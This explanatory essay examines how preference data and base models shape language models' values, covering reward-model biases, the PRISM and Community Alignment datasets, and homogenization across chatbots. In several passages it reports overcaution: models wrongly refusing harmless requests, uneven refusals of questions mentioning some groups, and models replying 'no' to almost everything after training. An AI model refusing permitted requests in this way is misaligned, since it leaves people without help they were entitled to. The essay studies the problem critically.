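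"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of small models. But nobody has shown which part of the pretraining data or process caused it.

### How much preference data closes the gap

For a controlled comparison, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They trained one pair of models on Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, and others on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection that does not overlap with Skywork. In an exploratory extension, they added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B.

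| Starting models | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely closes |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by Yang and colleagues | More than 630,000 | Remains large |

In the Skywork runs, the two reward models moved towards each other. The gap between them narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps and then stayed much the same. The Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose, while its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. The Llama-based model's scores for "families" and "marriages" rose, while its score for "decision" fell.

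This convergence is good evidence that the shared labels had an effect, but a second pass over the same pairs evidently did not complete the convergence. By step 4,000, the Llama-based model already ranked about 87% of token pairs as it would at the end of training.

The amount of data needed is large compared with the datasets that developers reuse. Zephyr used about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which would have left a gap in these runs. HH-RLHF has about 169,000 pairs, which might have been enough to close it. The threshold of 100,000 is a rough guide, though, because each point comes from a single trained model, and different pairs could contain more or less information about these values.

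The Qwen result is another reason not to treat 100,000 as a general rule. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and its distance from the others did not shrink during the Skywork run.

The highest-scoring individual words can be strange. When trained on Skywork, the Llama-based model ranked "groot" as the best answer to "the greatest thing ever", followed by "LOVE". The Qwen-based model ranked "ERCHANTABILITY" first, presumably a fragment of the "merchantability" disclaimers in software licences. Averages over long word lists are more trustworthy than any single top word. In the 2025 paper, an automated search for longer answers found patterns similar to those for single tokens, but these answers were only a few words long, so the patterns may not hold for something like an essay about immigration.

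### The pair that stayed apart

The outside pair in the last row of the table includes the "love" and "freedom" models from the original observation. Its training had two stages. According to the Hugging Face pages, the first stage used a public mixture of preference datasets, and the Gemma version finished with the Skywork pairs. Such mixtures, like the one Dong and colleagues assembled, often contain both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so both models may well have learned from the raters behind those datasets and still ended up far apart.

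However, Yang and colleagues used a method designed to preserve what the starting model knew. They kept the language model's original output layer next to the new scoring layer and trained both at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term rewards predicting preferences correctly, and the second keeps the network able to write text. With α at 0.01, the second term has little weight, but both layers use the same internal features, so the term makes training less likely to overwrite them. This made the reward models better on unfamiliar data. Christian and colleagues point out that it may also have preserved the base models' leanings.

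The number of preference pairs can also be a misleading measure of how much training a model received. In their paper, Yang and colleagues trained full models for one pass in batches of 512 pairs, so 632,000 pairs would give about 1,200 updates. The largest controlled run by Christian and colleagues used two passes in batches of 16, so 106,000 pairs gave about 13,000 updates. If the two outside models were trained with the paper's settings, their smaller number of updates could be part of the reason the gap survived. Training the same two base models on the same mixture without the text-writing term would help separate these explanations.

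Even a small inherited difference between reward models could have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose two teams use the same labels, but one team's reward model scores refusing a request about immigration 0.3 higher than complying, and the other's scores it only 0.1 higher. In the earlier example, where the model starts out refusing 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the first team's chatbot would refuse 69% of the time and the second team's 23%. Christian and colleagues did not train chatbots with their reward models, so it is unknown how far the preference for "freedom" or "love" carries over.

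### Telling a friend about a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did train chat models. They studied the conflict between honesty and kindness that arises when a friend has baked a bad cake and asks how it tastes. Psychologists had already built a mathematical model of how people choose their words in such situations, and the researchers fitted it to language models' answers.

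The speaker has a private opinion of the cake, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight remarks, such as "good", "amazing", "not good" or "not amazing". Each remark $u$ has a total value that combines three goals:

$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

The informational part, $U_{\text{inf}}$, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating. The social part, $U_{\text{soc}}$, is the average rating the listener will infer, because a higher rating is nicer to hear. The presentational part, $U_{\text{pre}}$, measures how well the remark makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance, φ, which runs from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure information). The weights ω add up to 1. The speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher total value.

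Consider a two-star cake, leaving out presentation for simplicity. Suppose a listener who hears "not good" has a 40% chance of guessing two stars and infers 1.6 stars on average. After "good", the chance is 5% and the average is 3.95 stars.

| Remark | Informational part | Social part | Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not good" | −0.92 | 1.60 | −0.41 | 0.59 |
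| "Good" | −3.00 | 3.95 | −1.61 | 1.17 |

A speaker who cares mostly about informing will tend to say "not good", while one who cares mostly about kindness will tend to say "good". To infer a language model's priorities from its remarks, Murthy and colleagues recorded which remarks it chose for cakes, poems and other creations of varying quality, then estimated which weights on goals like these best explained its choices. They also asked each model what it took the remarks to mean, so that an unusual understanding of "not amazing" would not be mistaken for an unusual value.

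In the original psychological study, people who wanted to be both kind and informative often balanced the two goals with indirect remarks, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". The task therefore tests the trade-off between these goals better than a question about whether honesty matters would.

### Two models, two datasets and two methods

Murthy and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with DPO or PPO. They tried all eight combinations. Every run began with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen answers.

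| Comparison | Weight on informing | Weight on kindness | Balance projected to the listener (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen instead of Llama | Higher in all combinations | Generally lower | Closer to pure information with DPO, about equal with PPO |
| UltraFeedback instead of HH-RLHF | Higher for both base models | Lower for both, most clearly with DPO | Near 1 for Qwen with either dataset under DPO |
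| DPO instead of PPO | Little difference | Little difference | Near 1 instead of about 0.7 for Qwen |

The researchers conclude that the base model matters more than the dataset or the training method. A dataset shifted a model's existing path but did not make the two models' overall profiles converge. Most of the change came in the first quarter of preference training, so stopping somewhat earlier would probably not have changed the results much.

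This ranking comes from comparing curves. The paper gives few numbers for these eight runs, so it is hard to say whether the base model mattered slightly more or several times as much. The runs also test only two options for each factor, so a less similar pair of datasets or a more similar pair of base models could reverse the ranking.

The datasets' effects were consistent with what their raters were asked to reward. Both base models changed in the same direction, as expected if the datasets are a common source of values.

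All four PPO runs ended at a similar projected balance, with φ of about 0.7, which may also reflect a common influence. PPO needs a reward model, and Murthy and colleagues used ArmoRM for both datasets. Each dataset's own labels therefore affected these runs only by determining which answers the model first learned to imitate. The weights on informing and presentation still differed between Qwen and Llama.

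The datasets' original raters may also have had some influence through ArmoRM. But ArmoRM is one of the six Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, so a developer who uses it to train Qwen might pass on some of Llama's leanings as well as the raters' preferences.

This experiment doesn't establish that pretraining caused the remaining difference, because Alibaba and Meta had already trained the starting models to be assistants, possibly with very different preference data. The experiment may also understate how much the starting models matter, since the shared round of supervised fine-tuning probably made Qwen and Llama more alike before preference training began.

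### Moving together without becoming alike

Under the DPO formula, the same labels can change two models' behavior without making it the same. In the earlier example, the labels raise one model's refusal rate from 10% to 69% and the other's from 50% to 95%, but the ratio between the two models' odds of refusing stays the same.

A reward model has no such built-in tie to its starting point, which may be why more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. But few preference pairs are likely to bear on whether freedom is better than love, so the reward model has to extrapolate from features it learned earlier. Inherited values should then matter most on subjects that the raters rarely saw. Neither group tested this directly, but if it's true, it would be a problem for contested political topics, which make up a small part of UltraFeedback.

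Other studies fit this explanation. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* tests methods for predicting how a dataset will change a model's values. On a dataset of buggy code, a method that used only the text failed, while one that used the starting model's internal activity had moderate success. This suggests that a dataset's effect may depend on the model, though the overall results were somewhat inconclusive. Arora and colleagues found that after preference training, the number of different values their models expressed stayed close to that of the starting model.

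Some shared traits may still come from preference data. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including gay people, Black people and Jews. They suspect the cause is training for harmlessness, in which such words often appear next to abuse. The low scores resemble the uneven refusals that Chehbouni and colleagues found after training on HH-RLHF. The cause is uncertain, though, because the reward models learned from various datasets and the pretrained models may have had the same bias.

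These results weaken the claim that shared preference data gives many models the same values, but not the claim that the same raters influenced them. The same labels can change two models' answers and still leave those answers different. Neither experiment measures moral authorship directly, because Christian and colleagues kept the labels fixed, and Murthy and colleagues changed the prompts and answers along with the labels. A further experiment could train two copies of each of several base models on the same pairs, using labels from a different plausible group of raters for each copy. This would show how much the choice of raters changed each model and whether the changes were similar across models.

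## Datasets built to record many people's values

To compare the influence of different groups of raters, researchers need a dataset that links each label to a person. HH-RLHF doesn't identify which worker made which choice, and GPT-4 made all the choices in UltraFeedback. Two newer public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, link each judgment to an individual rater. Their raters came from several countries and were encouraged to discuss their values with models.

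### A profile behind every rating

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through a crowdwork site in late 2023. The sample includes groups matched to the American and British censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, beliefs and wishes for AI, then held about six conversations. Two could be on any topic, two were on topics that reflected the participant's values, and two were on topics that were controversial in their community.

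Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. A pseudonymous ID links each of the 68,371 scores to the participant's survey, so a developer could train a model only on the ratings of, say, religious people over 55. But all participants had to speak English, and the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

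Kirk and colleagues used the US sample to test how much the choice of raters matters. They drew small groups of participants, let each group select the model it rated highest, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to select a model that others liked less. Groups of 100 white participants selected models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those selected by representative groups of 100, but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it was among the four on offer, compared with 25% for a random pick.

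However, people may prefer one model to another for reasons unrelated to values. In the survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, and that of answers that match their values at 54. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used a language model to classify participants' written feedback on the conversations about values and controversies. Participants gave agreement with their values as a reason for their preference in only 11.4% of this feedback. The true share is probably higher, because PRISM asked participants what an ideal conversation would have looked like, not why they had preferred one answer.

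### When all the answers lean the same way

Values may also seem to matter so little because the answers people chose between expressed similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice. If all the candidate answers are secular, nobody can express a preference for religious comfort.

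To find out how common such gaps are, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips, and picked one of four answers to each. Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. For each prompt, two answers represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary response.

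People's choices spread them across both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models were in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered.

The people probably differ less than these scores suggest. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. A typical American's score on each dimension would rest on only two or three choices, and so would vary widely by chance.

 

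But chance can't explain why nearly all the models ended up in the same corner. The survey also found wide differences within each country but few between countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political. For everyday questions, recruiting varied people within a country may matter more than adding countries.

Developers usually get several candidate answers by sampling a model repeatedly and independently. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $p$, the chance that four samples include at least one is $1-(1-p)^4$. Zhang and colleagues found that four samples included a traditional answer for 15% of prompts, averaged across models. If $p$ were the same for every prompt, $p$ would be about 4%, and a rater would have to read 23 answers for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Increasing the randomness of the sampling didn't reliably help. PRISM's use of many models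 doesn't solve the problem either, because the models share the same leaning.

### Asking for different answers

Zhang and colleagues address this by having one model write all four answers together, so that each can differ from the rest. They call this negatively correlated sampling. The main instruction is "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

When GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, every answer began with "Of course" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one recommended spending five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. A rater choosing among the second set can express a view about work and leisure. Across the survey prompts, writing the answers together raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share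 with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

To see whether models learn more from such answers, the researchers took about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM and collected candidates in three ways. GPT-4o then acted as a rater who always prefers one value, for example the more traditional answer. They trained Llama models on the results and had GPT-4o compare the new answers with those of the original model. These are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where 50% means no change:

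| Value the labels favour | One model, sampled repeatedly | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The rater follows the same rule throughout each row, so the differences come from the candidate answers. A rater who consistently prefers traditional answers has almost no influence in the first column and a great deal in the last. The choice of how to generate the answers therefore determines how much influence the rater can have. But the gain did not appear in every test. When the researchers put ten example answers in the 8B model's prompt instead of training it, the diverse answers worked worse than PRISM's for survival values.

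The experiment also had a simulated rater with perfectly consistent goals. Real minorities share a dataset with everyone else.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how people disagree about the same answers.

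### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

A model trained on data that records a disagreement may not reflect that disagreement. Suppose 100 people compare two replies to the grieving user, and 60 prefer the secular one while 40 prefer the religious one. If a developer pools their labels, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 0.41 in favour of the secular reply. The reward model then ranks the secular reply first for everyone, including the 40 people who preferred the religious one.

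As in the immigration example, the next stage of training widens the split. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the result for two answers as

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y$. If the base model gives each reply half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of the secular reply become $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives it 98% of the time.

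Slocum and colleagues propose a training objective with a separate setting, α, for how varied the answers should be. With the same even start, a model would give the secular reply 69% of the time at an α of 0.5 and 60% of the time at an α of 1, which matches the raters. Their models performed best somewhere between ordinary training and an exact match. One reason may be that some disagreement is just error, in which case following the majority helps. But a 60–40 split doesn't show whether the raters disagreed because of religious conviction or careless clicking.

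Even an exact match wouldn't serve the grieving user very well. A religious user would get the secular reply 60% of the time, and an atheist would get the religious one 40% of the time.

A reward model may not learn how divided raters were. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's label. Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a minority of low-income students who badly need information about a federal grant. Preference training gives their strong preference too little weight, because a comparison records only which answer a person chose. PRISM's sliders do record strength, but a developer loses this information by converting the scores into chosen and rejected answers. Even if the developer keeps the scores,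 they are hard to compare, because an 80 from one person may not mean the same as an 80 from another.

### Who decides what counts as diverse

Llama 3.3 70B generated every candidate answer in Community Alignment. The raters come from five countries, but they could choose only among the values represented in that one model's answers.

Llama also drafted the preset prompts that many people rated, and the researchers instructed it to avoid politics, health, hate speech and civil rights, which ruled out questions like "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Raters could bring up politics in their own prompts, and the instructions suggested it, but those prompts lack the planned overlap between raters that the preset ones have. The dataset is therefore least able to show how people disagree about identical answers on the most divisive subjects.

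The two dimensions in the survey and the training experiment can be hard to apply to answers about immigration. The instructions for GPT-4o describe survival values as a concern for economic security, "linked with a relatively ethnocentric outlook", while self-expression includes the "celebration of foreigners". An answer that supports immigration because immigrants fill jobs fits both descriptions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions don't cover all human values. They didn't name the dimensions when they prompted Llama for diverse answers for the dataset, so the values in those answers depended on Llama.

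The raters are also unrepresentative of the public. About 77% of the American raters had finished a university or similar course, a higher share than among the red-teaming workers Anthropic surveyed. Zhang and colleagues built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

To address the averaging problem, a developer could train a separate reward model for each group of raters, or for each person, instead of pooling their labels. So far, the gains in predicting people's choices have been small or hard to reproduce. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 raters into two groups. The groups' own reward models ranked 53.2% and 52.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 52.1% for a shared model, so all three were close to guessing.

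Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested individual reward models on both PRISM and Community Alignment. They gave person $u$ the reward function

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that an existing reward model produces for the prompt and answer, and $V$ picks out a few directions in which answers can differ. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is each person's adjustment to them. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much the adjustment contributes.

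For 200 English-language raters in Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64% of choices correctly, and the new shared weights raised this to 67%. The personal adjustments added no measurable improvement for these raters and no reliable benefit on PRISM. For new raters with only five comparisons each, the adjustments lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When the researchers added artificial personal preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that the method can find such preferences when they are strong enough.

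This doesn't settle whether people's values differ in ways a model could learn. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions on Community Alignment by giving individual raters their own weights on readable features, such as whether an answer uses lists. Eldagla and colleagues used the internal features of a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and those features may capture little of what people disagree about. They also report that a software bug affected the higher accuracies published for LoRe, an earlier method of the same kind.

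Even if personal reward models become more accurate, developers will need a way to use them. Training a separate chatbot for each user is expensive. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) discusses a cheaper option, in which a shared chatbot writes several answers and the user's reward model picks one. But if the chatbot writes only secular replies to a grieving user, the reward model can't pick a religious one. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using personal reward models as a jury, which keeps the disagreement visible until the vote, though someone has to choose the jurors and the voting rule.

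### Limited signs of adoption

Kirk and colleagues write that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard". Thousands of people were asked for their preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment, but it is unclear how many models have been trained on their answers. The easiest uses to find are research projects. For example, Bhatia and colleagues used PRISM's prompts to test models' stances, and *PEBS* (2026) used PRISM's ratings to train a reward model that matched 64% of the choices made by people outside its training data.

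HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback have a much clearer record of use in training than PRISM or Community Alignment. More than 200 models were tagged with HH-RLHF by 2024, and UltraFeedback was used to train popular chatbots such as Zephyr. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two newer open models, describe preference data from other sources. Companies that don't disclose their data may have used PRISM or Community Alignment, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that nobody did.

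Age explains part of the difference, since Community Alignment appeared only in 2025. It explains less of the difference for PRISM, which came out within a year of UltraFeedback. Both papers appeared at leading machine learning conferences, so obscurity is probably not the reason.

PRISM's format is probably a bigger obstacle. To make comparisons fair and quick, Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, but developers usually want a chatbot that can write at length. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with PRISM's short answers, some models began replying "no" to almost everything until the researchers strengthened the penalty for moving away from the base model. PRISM is also small, with about 27,000 rated exchanges, and participants' prompts overlap little. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that its method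 could not use the original dataset directly for that reason.

Community Alignment is larger than PRISM and has the overlap between annotators that PRISM lacks. But a developer who wants a single chatbot for everyone has little reason to look for data about who preferred what, because ordinary preference training ignores it. Nor does a model score higher on the benchmarks that helped make UltraFeedback popular by serving people who disagree with the majority.

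## Whether shared data concentrates moral authorship

If many developers train on the same preference dataset, their models will share the same habits. The moral worry is that the few people or the one judge model behind the dataset's labels will then in effect set norms for everyone who uses those models, though nobody appointed them to do so.

HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback reached many models, though mostly research models and small open chatbots. The concern about concentrated moral authorship also requires that similarity among the models' values does harm, that the shared labels cause that similarity, and that the people behind the labels lacked the standing to set norms for others.

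### When every system makes the same mistake

Suppose five chatbots each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who ask for harmless help, such as how to end a contract. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five learned the same mistakes from one source, they refuse the same people, and 1 person in 10 gets no help from any of them. A developer that tests only its own chatbot would measure a 10% error rate in both cases.

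Real systems would fall in between, but even a small shared source of mistakes makes it much more likely that every chatbot wrongly refuses the same person. Suppose 2% of people run into a mistake that all five chatbots share, and the rest of each chatbot's wrong refusals are independent. All five then refuse about 1 person in 50. That is 2,000 times the rate if all their mistakes were independent, although only a fifth of each chatbot's mistakes come from the shared source.

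Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They measure it by comparing how often all $k$ systems fail the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails})\times\cdots\times\Pr(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}.$$

Independent mistakes give a value of 1, and the five chatbots with one shared source give 10,000.

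Their main example is hiring, where a few vendors sell software that screens applications for hundreds of companies. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they argue that one rejection is an ordinary part of life, but that exclusion from every job keeps a person from taking part in society as an equal.

A chatbot's refusal is rarely that serious, because most people can still use a search engine or ask a friend. The nearest equivalent is the uneven refusals in models trained on HH-RLHF. It would be insulting, at the least, if every assistant refused to answer ordinary questions that mention Hispanic people.

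Identical mistakes hurt a person who needs one good answer, but they protect the public when someone makes a dangerous request. Suppose each of the five chatbots wrongly helps with 10% of dangerous requests. Someone planning a robbery needs only one chatbot to comply. If the mistakes are independent, at least one complies 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), but if they are identical, the figure is only 10%. The drawback is that a trick that works on one chatbot will also work on the other four.

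### Why a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

"Algorithmic monoculture" means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can cause harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, at some level of accuracy each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

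This happens because the second firm to choose must take the second name on the same list the first firm used, errors included. If it made its own ranking, it would judge the candidates independently, and its favourite might still be available. Each firm adopts the algorithm anyway because part of the harm falls on its rival, which is left with worse candidates when the first pick is more accurate. If the algorithm is accurate enough, its advantage outweighs the loss of a second independent judgment.

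The theorem doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because two users can receive the same good advice about a contract, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. The incentive may well be similar, though, since reusing UltraFeedback can be the best decision for each developer even if users as a whole would benefit from more variety. A second opinion from another chatbot is also much less useful if both make the same mistakes.

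Later work on monoculture in markets is less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total loss in its model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a result by Peng and Garg in which monoculture helps applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes more variable for people already at high risk.

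### What happened when models shared training data

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models trained on shared data make mistakes on the same cases. They used records of 1,000 German credit contracts and a large American census survey. From the census data, for example, they trained three models to predict whether a person has a job, how their income compares with the poverty line and whether they have health insurance. They compared models trained on the same people's records with models each trained on a separate random sample of the same population.

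Sharing records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, although their error rates were nearly identical with and without sharing. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages would have missed much of it.

This experiment is the most direct experimental support for the worry about shared data, but its models shared records and not labels, because each predicted something different. That is closer to several developers collecting new labels for UltraFeedback's prompts than to several developers reusing GPT-4's labels. Shared labels would probably make the models' mistakes coincide more, but the experiment doesn't measure that. The separate samples also came from one population, so they resemble two batches of labels from the same crowdwork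 site more than labels from two communities with different values.

Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. On a task with photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch made errors on the same people more often than models built from a shared pretrained model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that broad pretraining kept the pretrained models from learning the quirks of the small dataset. A strong base model might similarly reduce the influence of a preference dataset's quirks.

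### Do chatbots already give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, report that different models largely give similar answers to open-ended requests. They took 100 such requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases. The researchers then used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

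Jiang and colleagues compare those figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, but any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the similarity between answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt.

| Pairs of answers | Similarity |
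|---|---|
| Different prompts | About 0.11 (median) |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 (average for each pair of models) |

The least similar pairs of models are thus about as far apart as two answers with different ideas. Some convergence remains, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original study's pairs of answers passed a similarity threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs with different ideas. But the original pairs came from the same model, so they are better evidence that a model repeats itself than that models repeat one another.

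In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models asked for a metaphor about time overwhelmingly reply that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of the original study's answers that they could examine. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply have learned a human cliché. Neither study measured how often people would give the same answer.

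Metaphors are also a poor proxy for moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tests those judgments more directly by giving models short moral scenarios. Compared with people, most models put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity, but models from different companies still differed systematically. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models lean the same way on matters of opinion, and that this tendency is stronger within model families.

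### Other reasons for the resemblance

Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they mention shared data pipelines and training on other models' output as possibilities. Shared preference labels are one of many other possible causes.

Pretraining is the best-supported alternative. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three base models, which have only been pretrained, complete a metaphor after the words "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 usually compared it to a thief. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on about 1,000 examples, one of which called time a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model never used the sandwich and still chose the river in 48% of its answers. It needed five to seven copies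 of the sandwich example to learn the new comparison.

Fortier and colleagues also tracked the answers of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 through post-training. They found that the answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and that preference training made them only modestly more so. This evidence is weaker because they treat similarity above 0.7 as a sign of convergence, and answers with different ideas also score about 0.7.

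Later training can apparently give models with the same starting weights very different preferences. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares two models built from the same Llama weights, Meta's own chat model and one called Hermes. Their preferences were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.05), whereas those of Meta's model correlated at 0.60 with those of a DeepSeek model. But Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time, and that kind of noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

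Shared fine-tuning data may also make models more alike. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same UltraChat dialogues and then used them as judges. Bias towards their own answers fell from 10.5% to 2.1% for Llama and from 2.1% to 1.1% for Qwen, perhaps because the two models had started to write alike.

Some evidence suggests that preference training adds to the resemblance between models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that invite common misconceptions. Among copies of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the correlation between errors rose from 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.80 after DPO. But training that makes a model more consistent will make its copies agree. Errors by models from four different families correlated at only about 0.40.

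Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared Olmo 3 with Tulu 3 across the stages of training and found that later stages generally made their answers more similar in meaning. Both models learned from OpenAI judges that used versions of UltraFeedback's rubric, so shared preferences are a plausible reason. The study also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. Of the 21 measures of difference between models that changed significantly, 14 showed the models growing further apart, which is hard to reconcile with a steady drift towards one set of norms.

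Even separate preference datasets might push models in the same direction. According to research summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that a base model is already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Two companies that never shared a label could therefore both train their models to give conventional answers. None of these studies compares different models trained on shared labels with the same models trained on separate ones, so they don't show how much of the resemblance is due to HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback.

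### Who is the author?

If moral authorship means how far different judgments would have changed a model's answers, one party can have more of it without another having less. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss immigration, but would have discussed it if the raters had preferred compliance or if the developer had picked another dataset. Then the raters and the developer each had full control over the answer. Reusing the dataset extends the raters' influence to more models without reducing the influence of the developers who choose to reuse it.

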